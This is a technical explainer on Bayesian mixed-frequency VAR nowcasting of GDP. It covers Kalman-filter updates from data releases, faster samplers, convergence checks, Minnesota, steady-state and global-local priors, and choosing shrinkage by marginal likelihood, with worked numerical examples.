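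The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) said it could not give users specific guidance on how to handle the missing months. Different BLS products may mark the gap differently, although always with a footnote, according to *BLS handling of missing data*. A program that read the marker as a zero would give the model a very large false surprise.

The gap in prices is harder to handle in a model of growth rates than in one of levels, because the missing October index level removes the monthly inflation rates for both October and November. The forecaster still knows the change from September to November, however, and can add a measurement equation that makes the two missing rates add up to it.

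### How a release moves the nowcast

The correction that the filter made in the three-month example works for any release:

new nowcast = old nowcast + weight × (published figure − forecast of that figure)

The term in brackets is the surprise. Suppose the model predicted that industrial output would grow by 0.1 percent in August, and the published figure is 0.5 percent, so the surprise is 0.4 percentage points. If the weight is 0.5, the nowcast of GDP growth rises by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points, for example from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. Output growth of 0.1 percent would have left the nowcast unchanged, and zero growth would have lowered it by 0.05 points.

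The weight is a covariance divided by a variance, as in the stacked form. A series gets a large weight if it moves closely with GDP and contains little noise. When several figures come out together, the weights have to take account of how the surprises are related. Ankargren and Jonéus (2019), in *Simulation smoothing for nowcasting with large mixed-frequency VARs*, write the general update as

a(t|t) = a(t) + M(t) F(t)⁻¹ v(t)

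where a(t) is the estimate of the state before the release and a(t|t) the estimate after it. The surprises are in v(t), F(t) holds their variances and covariances, and M(t) holds their covariances with the state.

Suppose production and hours worked would each have a weight of 0.5 if used alone, and their surprises each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Both come in 0.4 points above forecast. Their joint weights are 0.5/1.6, or about 0.31 each, so the nowcast rises by 0.25 points. Adding the two separate effects would raise it by 0.4 points, because that counts their shared information twice.

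If production comes out first, it raises the nowcast by 0.20 points. It also raises the forecast for hours, so the hours figure is less of a surprise and adds only 0.05. In the opposite order, hours would add 0.20 and production 0.05. A series can therefore have a small contribution in a published breakdown because it came out late, even if it is just as informative as the others.

A release reduces uncertainty even when it contains no surprise. If the nowcast has a standard deviation of 1 point before the production figure comes out, and the production surprise has a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5, the release cuts the nowcast's variance by 0.5² × 1 = 0.25, from 1 to 0.75. The standard deviation falls to 0.87 points.

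These calculations hold the coefficients fixed. In a Bayesian VAR, each draw of the coefficients has its own weights, and the nowcast averages over the draws. If the forecaster re-estimates the model after a release, the coefficients change, and the nowcast can move by more or less than the surprise alone would move it.

### The first quarter of 2020, week by week

Cimadomo and colleagues applied this approach to US GDP growth in the first quarter of 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic reached the United States. They used all three of their mixed-frequency models to calculate nowcasts at the end of each of the first 18 weeks of the year. For the stacked model, they split each week's change in the nowcast into the effects of new real, nominal and financial data and of revisions to figures already published.

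All the nowcasts fell considerably once March figures started to come out in early April, and they kept falling as more data arrived. They fell late because of the data the models use. Even interest rates and credit spreads, which are available immediately, enter as monthly averages, so a model of this kind reacts late to a mid-month shock, however good its coefficients are. The first official GDP figure, on 29 April, was lower still, but within the stacked model's range of plausible outcomes.

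The stacked model's predictive distribution also widened as the data came in. Re-estimating the model on data that included the collapse must have caused this, because with fixed coefficients and shock variances, each new figure would have narrowed the distribution.

### Why large systems are slow

The Kalman filter updates the covariance matrix of the state every month. In the full state-space form, this means multiplying square matrices with n(p + 1) rows, where n is the number of series and p is the number of lags. With 100 series and 4 lags, the matrices have 500 rows. If the number of rows doubles, each multiplication takes about eight times as much computation. The sampler repeats all the monthly updates in each of its thousands of iterations.

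Schorfheide and Song's smaller state does not help at the ragged edge. Ankargren and Jonéus found that just two months with the full state can take up most of the computing time in a large model. Much of that work is unnecessary because the sampler redraws figures that are already known. Ankargren and Jonéus's adaptive method avoids this by adding only the missing series to the state.

In an example with 20 series, Ankargren and Jonéus say their adaptive method reduces the slowest calculation by almost four orders of magnitude. This looks like a miscount, because for the matrix sizes they give, ordinary multiplication takes about 160,000 steps with the full state and 2,500 with theirs, a factor of about 65. Their measured times are more informative. With 120 series, going from 3 to 12 lags raised the time per draw from 1.1 to 14.1 seconds with the older method, but only from 0.8 to 1.1 seconds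 with the adaptive one. The adaptive method is just as accurate, since both methods give identical draws if they start from the same random numbers.

Chan and colleagues avoid the month-by-month filter altogether. Their precision-based sampler draws every hidden value in the sample at once from a single large normal distribution. This is fast because the inverse of the covariance matrix, known as the precision matrix, consists mostly of zeros. In the three-month example, before the GDP figure comes out, the two matrices are as follows, with rows and columns for July, August and September:

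covariance = 0.75 × [1 1 1; 1 2 2; 1 2 3]

precision = 1.33 × [2 −1 0; −1 2 −1; 0 −1 1]

The matrix entries linking July and September are zero because July GDP adds no information about September once August is known. For one quarterly series over 354 months, with six lags, only about 4,600 of the 125,000 entries are nonzero, and the computer can skip the rest.

The monthly values must average exactly to published GDP for the quarter. The sampler first draws a path without this constraint and then shifts it to match. If a draw in the three-month example averages 1.4 instead of 1.7, the sampler adds 0.19 to July, 0.32 to August and 0.39 to September, in the same proportions as the filter's corrections.

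A faster way of drawing the hidden values helps most in small systems, because drawing the coefficients takes up more of the time in larger ones. *Variational inference for steady-state BVARs* (Gustafsson and Villani, 2025) reports that, for some priors, drawing the coefficients requires inverting a matrix with a row for every coefficient in the model. Doubling the number of series then multiplies the number of coefficients by four and the work by 64. Gustafsson and Villani also note that researchers often choose simpler priors just to save time.

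Software can speed up estimation when the data have no hidden values. *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (2026) describes a program that draws a few hyperparameters in sequence and all the other parameters independently, so the independent draws can run on several processors at once. A Gibbs sampler is harder to run in parallel because each round starts from the previous one.

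Gustafsson and Villani replace the sampler with variational inference, which approximates the posterior with the closest distribution of a simpler form. Their model is a steady-state BVAR, which has a prior on the long-run mean of each series. In the approximation, they treat the lag coefficients, the long-run means and the shock covariances as independent, and update the distribution of each in turn until the distributions stop changing. When a new quarter of data arrives, the previous solution is a good starting point, so re-estimation is very quick.

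The main drawback of variational inference is that it can understate uncertainty. When simulated data were close to a random walk and the prior on the long-run means was weak, it severely understated the variance of those means and made long-range forecast intervals too narrow. With a more realistic prior, the forecasts were indistinguishable from the Gibbs sampler's. When Gustafsson and Villani compared six values of overall tightness on US data, the same value was most probable under both methods, but its probability was 0.84 with variational inference and 0.66 with the Gibbs sampler.

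The table compares reported times. The precision-based figures come from *High-Dimensional Conditionally Gaussian State Space Models with Missing Data*, the later version of the work by Chan and colleagues, which used 300 months of simulated data.

| Method | Model | Time | Time with older methods | Difference in results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision-based sampler | 1 quarterly and 5 monthly series | 0.6–0.7 minutes | 5–7 minutes | Negligible |
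| Precision-based sampler | 1 quarterly and 15 monthly series | 13 minutes | 16–61 minutes | Negligible |
| Precision-based sampler | 5 quarterly and 15 monthly series | 35–38 minutes | 51–106 minutes | Negligible |
| Adaptive smoother | About 120 series, 13 lags | About 7 hours | About 24 hours | None |
| Variational inference | 7 quarterly series, estimated 188 times | 226 seconds | Over 40,000 seconds | Some variances too small |

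Ankargren and Jonéus estimated the times for the adaptive smoother by adding their own measurements to another team's 5.5 hours for a monthly model. The other comparison somewhat favors variational inference, because the Gibbs sampler ran 100,000 rounds each time. With 20,000 rounds, as in Schorfheide and Song, the sampler would still have taken roughly 8,000 seconds, or 35 times as long as variational inference. Gustafsson and Villani used only quarterly series, so their times do not include drawing hidden monthly values.

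### Signs that a sampler has failed

A sampler that has gone wrong still produces a nowcast, and often a plausible one. Forecasters therefore look for several warning signs:

- Separate runs give different answers. Schorfheide and Song repeated their estimation and found that the average forecasts generally varied by less than 0.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Their typical forecast errors were 10 to 200 basis points, so the simulation noise hardly mattered.
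- The average keeps drifting. Schorfheide and Song plotted the average forecast after 500 retained draws, 1,000, 1,500 and so on up to 10,000. A line that is still rising or falling at the end means that the sampler needs more rounds.
- The draws swing wildly for a while and then settle down again. Gustafsson and Villani saw this in the long-run means when the coefficients came close to a random walk, where the data contain little information about a long-run mean.
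- The drawn monthly values do not average to published GDP. If the model imposes the average exactly, this points to a programming error.
- The sampler cannot recover hidden values that the researcher already knows. Chan and colleagues tested this on simulated data. With five quarterly and four monthly series, the mean squared error was 2.14 for the Kalman-based method but 0.90 and 0.22 for two versions of their own. All three should have given nearly the same answer, so even the gap between their own two versions suggests numerical trouble or too few tests. They had simulated only 10 data sets. The later version used 100 data sets for each of a different set of models and found almost no difference between the methods.

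Successive draws can also be highly correlated. If the correlation between draws k steps apart is ρ^k, N draws contain about as much information as N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.99, 10,000 draws are equivalent to only about 50 independent draws. If the predictive distribution has a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 50 independent draws has a standard error of 0.28 points. This is larger than the 0.2-point effect of the industrial output release in the example above, so a forecaster who re-ran the sampler after the release could easily mistake simulation noise for the effect of the release.

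## Writing down the shrinkage prior

The forecaster needs a prior for every coefficient to run the Gibbs sampler. The monthly model of Schorfheide and Song has 726 lag coefficients, too many to consider one by one. The Minnesota prior covers all of them with a short formula and a few hyperparameters.

### The Minnesota prior

Let φᵢⱼ(l) be the coefficient on lag l of variable j in the equation for variable i. In the version that Cimadomo and colleagues use, each coefficient has a normal prior with

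mean = 1 if i = j and l = 1, and 0 otherwise

standard deviation = (λ / l) × (σᵢ / σⱼ)

Under the prior means, every variable follows a random walk, which is a poor starting point for a series that keeps returning to the same level. Cimadomo and colleagues therefore set the prior mean of the coefficient on the first own lag to 0 instead of 1 for the purchasing managers' index and an index of policy uncertainty.

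The hyperparameter λ is the overall tightness. *A mixed-frequency Bayesian vector autoregression with a steady-state prior* (Ankargren, Unosson and Yang, 2018) describes 0.2 as a common default. We divide by l to make the prior tighter for longer lags, because recent months usually contain more information about the next one.

The ratio σᵢ/σⱼ adjusts for differences in the variables' units. Each σ² is the variance of a variable's shocks, which the forecaster can estimate from the residuals of a regression of that variable on its own lags. Strictly, σᵢ² in the numerator is the VAR's shock variance, which the sampler draws. The table uses λ = 0.2 and assumed typical monthly shocks of 0.6 percent for industrial production and 0.15 percentage points for unemployment.

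| Lag | A variable's own lags | Unemployment in the production equation | Production in the unemployment equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.267 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.013 |

The prior gives the coefficient on the first own lag a 95 percent chance of being between about 0.6 and 1.4. The 0.8 in the third column is equally tight after adjusting for units, though it looks looser. With a coefficient of 0.8, a typical unemployment shock of 0.15 points changes production by 0.12 percent, which is 0.2 times a typical production shock.

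Many versions of the Minnesota prior shrink the coefficients on other variables' lags more than those on a variable's own lags. For example, *Fast and Accurate Variational Inference for Large Bayesian VARs with Stochastic Volatility* (2022) uses one hyperparameter for own lags and another for other variables' lags. The formula above has only λ because Cimadomo and colleagues chose a prior whose posterior has a known form. Such a prior must have the same relative tightness in every equation, so if it is loose on lagged production in the production equation, it must be loose on lagged production in all the others too. The known form lets the sampler draw all the coefficients together quickly.

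### Artificial observations

A forecaster can impose this prior by adding made-up data to the sample and running an ordinary regression. Take the equation y = φx + u, where the shock u has standard deviation σ. A normal prior for φ with mean m and standard deviation τ has the same effect as one extra observation with

x* = σ/τ and y* = mσ/τ

In the earlier one-coefficient example, least squares gave 0.40 with a standard error of 0.2, and the prior had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If σ = 1, the sum of x² in the real data is 25 and the sum of xy is 10. The artificial observation is x* = 10 and y* = 0. Least squares on the enlarged sample gives 10 / (25 + 100) = 0.08, the same posterior mean as before.

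In a VAR, each artificial observation is a whole made-up month. Schorfheide and Song's first one has production at λ₁s₁ last month and again this month, with everything else at zero, including the constant. Here λ₁ is their tightness hyperparameter and s₁ measures the scale of production. The production equation for that month is

λ₁s₁ = λ₁s₁ φ₁₁ + u₁, so φ₁₁ ~ N(1, σ₁² / (λ₁²s₁²))

In the unemployment equation, the left-hand side is zero, so the same artificial month gives the coefficient on last month's production a prior mean of 0. That one month sets the prior on last month's production in all eleven equations, so this method cannot treat own lags differently from other lags.

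With eleven variables and six lags, the Minnesota prior requires 66 artificial months of data. Schorfheide and Song add 11 for the shock covariances and 12 for beliefs about the long run, for a total of 89, compared with 355 real months in their first sample.

### Beliefs about the long run

The Minnesota prior treats each coefficient separately, but a VAR's long-run behaviour depends on their sum. With λ = 0.2 and the 17 lags in Cimadomo and colleagues' state-space model, the sum of a variable's own lag coefficients has a prior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.25. The variable would return to a fixed level fairly quickly if the sum were 0.9, and would explode if it were 1.1.

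A sum slightly below 1 causes a less obvious problem in a model of log levels. If GDP starts the sample far below the long-run level the model implies, the model can fit decades of growth as a predictable rise from the starting value to that level. Such a model fits the past very well but forecasts badly. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2019) showed that starting values explain an implausibly large share of past movements in VARs with flat priors.

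The sum-of-coefficients prior, which Doan, Litterman and Sims proposed in 1984, adds one artificial month of data per variable. In the month for production, production and all its lags equal its average, x̄, and everything else is zero. This expresses the belief that a series that has stayed at some level for months will probably remain there, whatever the other variables do. The prior pulls the sum of the coefficients on each variable's own lags toward one, but the individual coefficients can still differ from their random-walk values. Own-lag coefficients of 1.3 and −0.3, for example, sum to exactly one and describe a series whose changes tend to continue.

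The effect is easier to see with the VAR rewritten in changes:

Δx(t) = c + Π x(t−1) + (lagged changes) + u(t), where Π = Φ₁ + … + Φₚ − I

Π contains the effects of last month's levels on this month's changes, and the sum-of-coefficients prior shrinks it toward zero. If Π were exactly zero, the levels would have no effect, and the model could not forecast that consumer spending will return to its usual ratio to GDP. Being able to make such forecasts was the main reason for working in levels.

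The dummy-initial-observation prior, from Sims (1993), is less restrictive. It adds one artificial month that includes the constant and sets every variable, current and lagged, to its average. This expresses the belief that if all the variables have been at their averages, they will probably stay there. Suppose the only variable is the unemployment rate, with an average of 5 percent and lag coefficients that sum to 0.95. The artificial month then pulls the constant toward 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, the value that keeps unemployment at 5 percent. If the coefficients sum to 1, it pulls the constant toward 0. Because this prior restricts the variables only jointly, it allows stable ratios between them. Cimadomo and colleagues add it to the sum-of-coefficients prior in their stacked and cube-root models.

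Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri's own proposal, the prior for the long run, lets the forecaster specify which ratios are likely to be stable. With the logarithms of investment and output, the forecaster would define two combinations, investment plus output and investment minus output. The first follows the economy's growth trend, so its level should have little effect on future changes. The second is the logarithm of a ratio, and a high ratio may well predict slower investment growth. The prior for the effect of combination i on variable k has a mean of 0 and

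standard deviation = ϕᵢ σₖ / |value of combination i at the start of the sample|

where ϕᵢ is a separate hyperparameter for each combination. If each "combination" is simply one of the variables, this becomes the sum-of-coefficients prior.

Monti and Van Keirsbilck (2026), in *The transmission of shocks across sectors and the dynamics of sectoral prices*, a European Central Bank working paper published in August, took the combinations from input-output tables. These tables record how much each US industry spends on the products of every other industry. Monti and Van Keirsbilck's BVAR covers 35 producer price indices as well as industrial production, consumer prices and the policy interest rate. For each industry, the combination is its log price minus the log prices of its inputs, weighted by their share of the industry's gross output:

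pᵢ − (Ωᵢ₁p₁ + Ωᵢ₂p₂ + …)

If the steel industry spends 30 percent of its gross output on energy and energy prices rise by 10 percent, the combination falls by 3 percent until steel prices respond. The prior allows that gap to help predict steel prices, but the data determine how much it helps. An earlier network VAR by Mlikota (2023) was stricter, because it allowed shocks to spread between industries only along the links in the tables.

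Monti and Van Keirsbilck's forecasts of headline inflation were more accurate than those of a BVAR with the Minnesota prior, and about as accurate as those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They take this as confirmation that the input-output tables contain useful information. The comparison with the Minnesota prior cannot establish that by itself, because part of the gain could come from adding any long-run prior. A model with the sum-of-coefficients prior would be a better benchmark. The estimated effects of an oil price shock on consumer prices were also larger and more persistent with the input-output prior than without it.

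### The steady-state prior

Forecasters often have a clear idea of where a series will settle. A central bank with an inflation target of 2 percent, for instance, expects inflation to average about 2 percent. In an ordinary VAR, it is hard to use such knowledge because the long-run mean is not one of the parameters. With one variable and one lag, the mean is

μ = c / (1 − φ)

With c = 0.2, the mean is 2 if φ is 0.90, 4 if φ is 0.95 and 10 if φ is 0.98. A reasonable-looking prior for c and φ can therefore imply a very strange one for μ. Villani (2009) solved the problem by writing the model in terms of deviations from the mean:

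x(t) − μ = φ [x(t−1) − μ] + u(t)

The forecaster can now give μ its own prior, such as a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The same change works with many variables and lags. Sweden's central bank uses a model with this prior as one of its main forecasting tools.

The method requires series with a long-run mean, which a random walk lacks. It therefore suits growth rates, interest rates and unemployment, but not the level of GDP. The sampler must also draw the means in an extra step each round.

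Ankargren, Unosson and Yang (2019), in *A Flexible Mixed-Frequency Vector Autoregression with a Steady-State Prior*, tested the method on US data. They used ten monthly and three quarterly series from 1980 to 2018, with growth rates for the trending ones. Their state-space model had 12 monthly lags, an overall tightness of 0.2 and prior standard deviations that fall in proportion to the lag, as in the table above. They forecast every month from January 2005, using the figures available on about the tenth of the month. Most series came from the original vintages, though the share index did not, and neither did hours worked before 2011. The priors for the long-run means included the following:

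| Series | Prior mean | Prior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2 | 0.5 |
| Consumer price inflation | 2 | 0.5 |
| Unemployment rate | 6 | 1 |
| Federal funds rate | 5 | 0.7 |
| Residential investment growth | 3 | 1.5 |

The benchmark was a quarterly VAR that also had a steady-state prior. The next table gives the RMSE of GDP growth forecasts from models with constant shock variances, divided by the benchmark's RMSE. A ratio below 1 means the mixed-frequency model was more accurate. In the hierarchical version, the forecaster sets only the prior means, and the model estimates how tight the prior is around each one.

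| Prior | Current quarter | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Steady-state | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Hierarchical steady-state | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.99 |

The choice among these priors made no difference to the nowcast. All three models were 10 percent more accurate than the benchmark, and the whole gain came from the monthly data. At longer horizons, the steady-state prior reduced the RMSE relative to the Minnesota prior, by about 7 percent at four quarters and 9 percent at eight.

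This is to be expected. Suppose GDP growth closes half of its gap from the long-run mean each quarter. Raising the mean from 2 to 2.5 percent then adds 0.25 points to the forecast one quarter ahead, but almost 0.5 points to the forecast eight quarters ahead. The mean has less effect on the estimate for the current quarter because monthly figures have already replaced much of the forecast.

The density forecasts followed a similar pattern. Ankargren and colleagues report minus twice the log score, so lower is better and differences are twice as large as in the log score. All three models beat the benchmark's GDP nowcast by 0.23, or about 0.12 in log score. When Ankargren and colleagues scored the forecasts against the second published GDP figure instead of the latest one, the Minnesota prior was marginally ahead for the nowcast, at 0.83 against 0.84, but the steady-state prior was still clearly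 better at eight quarters, at 0.96 against 1.06. Their significance tests compare each model only with the benchmark, so small differences between the priors may be due to chance.

The model with the steady-state prior forecast the federal funds rate eight months ahead slightly better than the one with the Minnesota prior, with RMSEs of 0.90 and 0.94 relative to a monthly benchmark, even though the steady-state prior for the rate looks badly wrong in hindsight. It put a 95 percent probability on a long-run mean between 3.6 and 6.4 percent, but the actual rate was close to zero from the end of 2008 to late 2015.

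In the earlier Swedish test, Ankargren and colleagues used five series to forecast GDP growth at the end of each month from January 2004 to November 2015. The mixed-frequency model with the steady-state prior was the most accurate overall, but its advantage over the Minnesota version was often negligible. For nowcasts before the financial crisis, the models with the Minnesota prior had smaller errors. The evidence from both countries therefore supports the steady-state prior for forecasts a year or two ahead, but not for nowcasts.

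### Priors that spare a few coefficients

The Minnesota prior applies the same tightness to every coefficient at a given lag, after adjusting for units. If most coefficients are zero and a few are large, no single tightness suits them all. Suppose least squares gives estimates of 0.05 and 0.80, each with a standard error of 0.1. A prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 halves both, to 0.025 and 0.40. The first change probably removes noise, but the second removes half of an effect that the data strongly support.

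A global-local prior gives each coefficient its own standard deviation. A global hyperparameter sets the general level of shrinkage, and a local one adjusts it for each coefficient. If the local standard deviations were 0.03 and 0.5, the two estimates would become 0.004 and 0.77. The sampler draws these standard deviations along with the other parameters, so the forecaster doesn't choose them. It will almost never draw a coefficient near 0.80 together with a standard deviation of 0.03.

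One common version is the normal-gamma prior. For a coefficient b with prior mean m,

b ~ N(m, ω)

ω ~ Gamma(shape = ϑ, rate = ½ϑλ)

The mean of ω is 2/λ, so a larger global hyperparameter λ means more shrinkage. The shape ϑ determines how unequal the local variances are. At ϑ = 0.1, half of the local standard deviations are less than 8 percent of the overall one, while a few are much larger. The distribution of b therefore has a sharp peak at m and heavy tails. Its excess kurtosis is 3/ϑ, which is 30 in this case, compared with 0 for a normal distribution.

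The hierarchical steady-state model of Ankargren and colleagues applies this prior to the long-run means. It allowed the means for hours worked, industrial production and the federal funds rate to move further from their prior values. It was less accurate than the ordinary steady-state prior for GDP growth eight quarters ahead, but more accurate for residential investment (relative RMSEs of 0.98 and 1.01). That makes sense if the forecaster had a good idea of long-run GDP growth but only a vague one of long-run residential investment.

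A global-local prior on the lag coefficients is flexible but usually leaves out useful features of the Minnesota prior, such as the declining importance of longer lags. Chan (2021) combined the two in priors he called Minnesota-type adaptive hierarchical priors. Chan and colleagues report that these produced better forecasts than either the Minnesota prior or conventional global-local priors, and they used them in a mixed-frequency VAR with quarterly GDP and 21 monthly series to estimate past monthly GDP. That application does not show whether the combined prior also improves nowcasts. Local variances also make the prior differ between equations, so the sampler can no longer use the fast method of drawing all the coefficients jointly.

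### Tightness in different papers

Papers use "tightness" for at least three different quantities. It is a standard deviation in the formula of Cimadomo and colleagues and a variance in Chan, Jacobi and Zhu (2020). In Schorfheide and Song, it multiplies the artificial observations, so a larger value means a tighter prior.

There is a further difference in how Schorfheide and Song adjust for units. Their s is the standard deviation of the series itself in a period before the sample, whereas Cimadomo and colleagues use the standard deviation of its residuals. To translate, let σ be the standard deviation of the shocks. The prior standard deviation of the first own lag is then

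- λ in Cimadomo and colleagues
- √κ in Chan, Jacobi and Zhu, where κ is their variance hyperparameter
- (σ/s) / λ₁ in Schorfheide and Song

The table shows how each would write the same two priors for a series with σ/s = ¼.

| Notation | Prior standard deviation of 0.2 | Prior standard deviation of 0.4 | A larger number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cimadomo and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.4 | Less shrinkage |
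| Chan, Jacobi and Zhu | 0.04 | 0.16 | Less shrinkage |
| Schorfheide and Song | 1.25 | 0.625 | More shrinkage |

The rate at which the prior tightens with the lag has the same problem. Cimadomo and colleagues report it as 2 and Ankargren and colleagues as 1, but the priors are identical, because the first number is the power of the lag in the variance and the second is its power in the standard deviation.

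Even a correct translation can mislead. Schorfheide and Song's monthly model has λ₁ = 0.09 and a lag power of 4.3 for the standard deviation. With σ/s = ¼, the prior standard deviations are about 2.8 at lag 1, 0.14 at lag 2, 0.025 at lag 3 and 0.001 at lag 6. The conventional values at those lags are 0.2, 0.1, 0.067 and 0.033. Schorfheide and Song's prior is therefore far looser at the first lag and far tighter from the third onward, so no single number shows which of the two is tighter overall.

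Their sum-of-coefficients prior further complicates the comparison. It gives the sum of a variable's own lag coefficients a standard deviation of σ/(λ₄x̄), with λ₄ = 2.7. For an index that averages 100, x̄ is the logarithm of 100, or 4.6. If the monthly shock is 0.6 percent, the standard deviation is about 0.0005, so the sum is almost certain to be very close to 1. The first lag is therefore much less free than it would be with the 2.8 alone. The restriction also depends on the base of the index. If the same series averaged 1, x̄ would be about 0 and the restriction would almost disappear.

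Tightness is also hard to compare between monthly and quarterly models. With λ = 0.2, a coefficient on the value a year earlier has a prior standard deviation of 0.05 in a quarterly VAR, where it is lag 4, but 0.017 in a monthly VAR, where it is lag 12. The number of variables also matters, because larger models generally need more shrinkage. It is safest to compare the implied standard deviations of particular coefficients, and only between models with the same series, frequency and transformations.

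### How the prior shapes monthly GDP

In a state-space model, the prior applies to the monthly behaviour of GDP, which nobody observes. Suppose log GDP was 0 in June and averaged 1.7 percent above that over the third quarter, and GDP is the only series in the model. If the monthly coefficient is 1, as in a random walk, the most likely path for July, August and September is 1.09, 1.82 and 2.19. If the coefficient is 0.5, the path is 1.41, 1.92 and 1.77. Both paths average 1.7, so the published figure is consistent with either.

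The forecasts for the fourth quarter, however, differ widely. The random walk stays at 2.19, so the quarterly average grows by about 0.5 percent. With a coefficient of 0.5, GDP falls back toward its June level, and the quarterly average drops by about 1.2 percent. A long history of quarterly figures would help distinguish the two cases, but each quarterly figure contains much less information about monthly dynamics than three monthly figures would.

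The prior therefore has more influence on the coefficients of quarterly series. In the one-coefficient example, if quarterly observation tripled the variance of the data estimate, the data's weight would fall from 0.2 to about 0.08. The same effect arises in the Gibbs sampler, where a prior that pulls GDP toward a random walk makes the drawn monthly paths look more like random walks, and the next regression uses those paths as data.

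These paths are uncertain, as a comparison of monthly GDP estimates shows. Schorfheide and Song compared their estimates with a series that Stock and Watson (2010) built from monthly information on the components of GDP. The two series were positively correlated, but Schorfheide and Song's was somewhat smoother, and their ups and downs did not always coincide. Schorfheide and Song attribute the difference to the source data. The prior may also have contributed, because it affects how the model divides a quarter's growth among its months.

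Centring the prior on a random walk also implies different things at different frequencies. In a quarterly VAR, it means that growth in one quarter does not help predict growth in the next. A monthly random walk averaged into quarters produces a correlation of 4/19, or about 0.21, between growth in successive quarters. This correlation comes from the carry-over between quarters described in the earlier example of a jump in September.

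A random-walk prior causes a different problem in the stacked form, where each variable's own first lag is its value three months earlier. Cimadomo and colleagues centre their stacked model on a random walk too, so under their prior means the forecast for July production is April's figure, although June's is already known. If production follows a monthly random walk, this forecast has three times the error variance of one based on June. The data can correct the coefficients, but the prior shrinks them towards values that ignore May and June.

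The stacked nowcast also depends on the covariances between shocks, which the usual prior barely shrinks. Cimadomo and colleagues use the weakest prior of its type that still has a mean, and they centre it on covariances of zero. With 121 quarters of data, it reduces the estimated covariances by less than 1 percent. Changing λ affects them only through the residuals.

The Minnesota formula also needs the standard deviation of GDP's monthly shocks, which is unknown too. For their state-space model, Cimadomo and colleagues estimate it from the same smooth curve that starts their sampler. Schorfheide and Song use the standard deviation of the quarterly values. A smooth curve has small residuals, so it can make monthly GDP look more predictable than it is. If the resulting estimate is a third of the true value, the prior on lagged GDP is three times looser than intended in every equation, and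 a nominal tightness of 0.2 works like 0.6 for GDP's own first lag.

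## Choosing how strong the shrinkage should be

A tightness of 0.2 can mean strong shrinkage in one model and weak shrinkage in another, so a value that worked in one paper may not suit the next model. Brave, Butters and Justiniano (2019), in *Forecasting economic activity with mixed frequency BVARs*, found that the method of selecting the prior strongly influences how well these models forecast US GDP growth. A forecaster can use a conventional value, choose the one with the highest marginal likelihood or the best past forecasts, or estimate the hyperparameters along with the model's other parameters.

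### Conventional values

The simplest procedure ignores the data:

λ = 0.2, with prior standard deviations proportional to 1/l

Fixing the shrinkage at conventional values takes no computing time, and changes in the nowcast never come from a change in the prior. However, the values come from experience with other data sets and are not optimised for the one in use. The conventions also differ. *Efficient Selection of Hyperparameters in Large Bayesian VARs Using Automatic Differentiation* (Chan, Jacobi and Zhu, 2019) uses as its benchmark a prior with a variance of 0.05 divided by the lag. The standard deviation at the first lag is 0.22, close to the usual 0.2, but at the fourth lag it is still half as large as at the first, compared with a quarter under the formula above. A conventional prior can therefore be about right at the first lag and much too loose at longer ones, and the procedure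 has no check that would reveal this.

### Maximising the marginal likelihood

The most common data-based procedure is

λ̂ = the λ with the highest log p(Y | λ)

where Y is the whole data set and p(Y | λ) is the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model gives to the data after averaging over all possible coefficients, weighted by the prior. Econometricians call this empirical Bayes. The Chicago Fed selects hyperparameters by empirical Bayes methods for its forecasting model ALEX, and it does not adjust the resulting forecasts by judgement.

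The marginal likelihood is closely connected to forecasting. Any joint probability is a product of conditional ones, so

p(Y | λ) = p(y(1) | λ) × p(y(2) | y(1), λ) × … × p(y(T) | y(1), …, y(T−1), λ)

and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(Y | λ) = Σ log p(y(t) | y(1), …, y(t−1), λ)

Each term is the log score of a one-step-ahead forecast, based on the posterior distribution of the coefficients given the data from earlier periods. A prior that is too loose or too tight makes these forecasts worse and so lowers the sum.

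Suppose a series equals an unknown constant plus a shock with a variance of 1. The prior for the constant has a mean of 0, and the first two observations are both 2.

| Prior standard deviation | Log score, first figure | Log score, second figure | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.919 | −2.919 | −5.838 |
| 1 | −2.266 | −1.455 | −3.721 |
| 10 | −3.246 | −1.263 | −4.509 |

With a prior standard deviation of 0, the model forecasts 0 both times. With 1, it raises its second forecast from 0 to 1. With 10, it raises its second forecast to 1.98 and has the best score for the second figure, but its first forecast was so vague that its total score is lower than with 1.

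In a VAR with no hidden values and the kind of prior that Schorfheide and Song use, the sum has an exact formula, so the forecaster doesn't have to make the forecasts one by one. If only the prior on the coefficients changes, the formula in Chan and colleagues reduces to

log p(Y | λ) = constant − (n/2) ln |I + V Z′Z| − ((ν + T)/2) ln |Ŝ|

Here n is the number of variables, T the number of periods and Z the table of lagged values. V contains the prior variances of the coefficients before scaling by the shock variances, and ν is the weight of the prior on the shock covariances. Ŝ grows when the model fits the data badly or when the coefficients move away from their prior means. Loosening the prior reduces Ŝ but increases the middle term, which penalizes flexibility.

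The same trade-off appears in the earlier one-coefficient example, where least squares gave 0.40 with a standard error of 0.2. Raising the prior standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.35 improves the fit by 1.1 log points but adds 0.6 to the penalty. Raising it further to 1 improves the fit by only 0.4 but adds 0.9 to the penalty, so the best value is near 0.35.

λ applies to hundreds of coefficients, so their estimates can be used together to choose the prior, even though each one alone is weak evidence. Suppose 100 least-squares estimates each have a standard error of 0.2, and their average square is 0.05. Sampling error accounts for 0.2² = 0.04 of this. The remaining 0.01 is the best estimate of the prior variance, which gives a prior standard deviation of 0.1.

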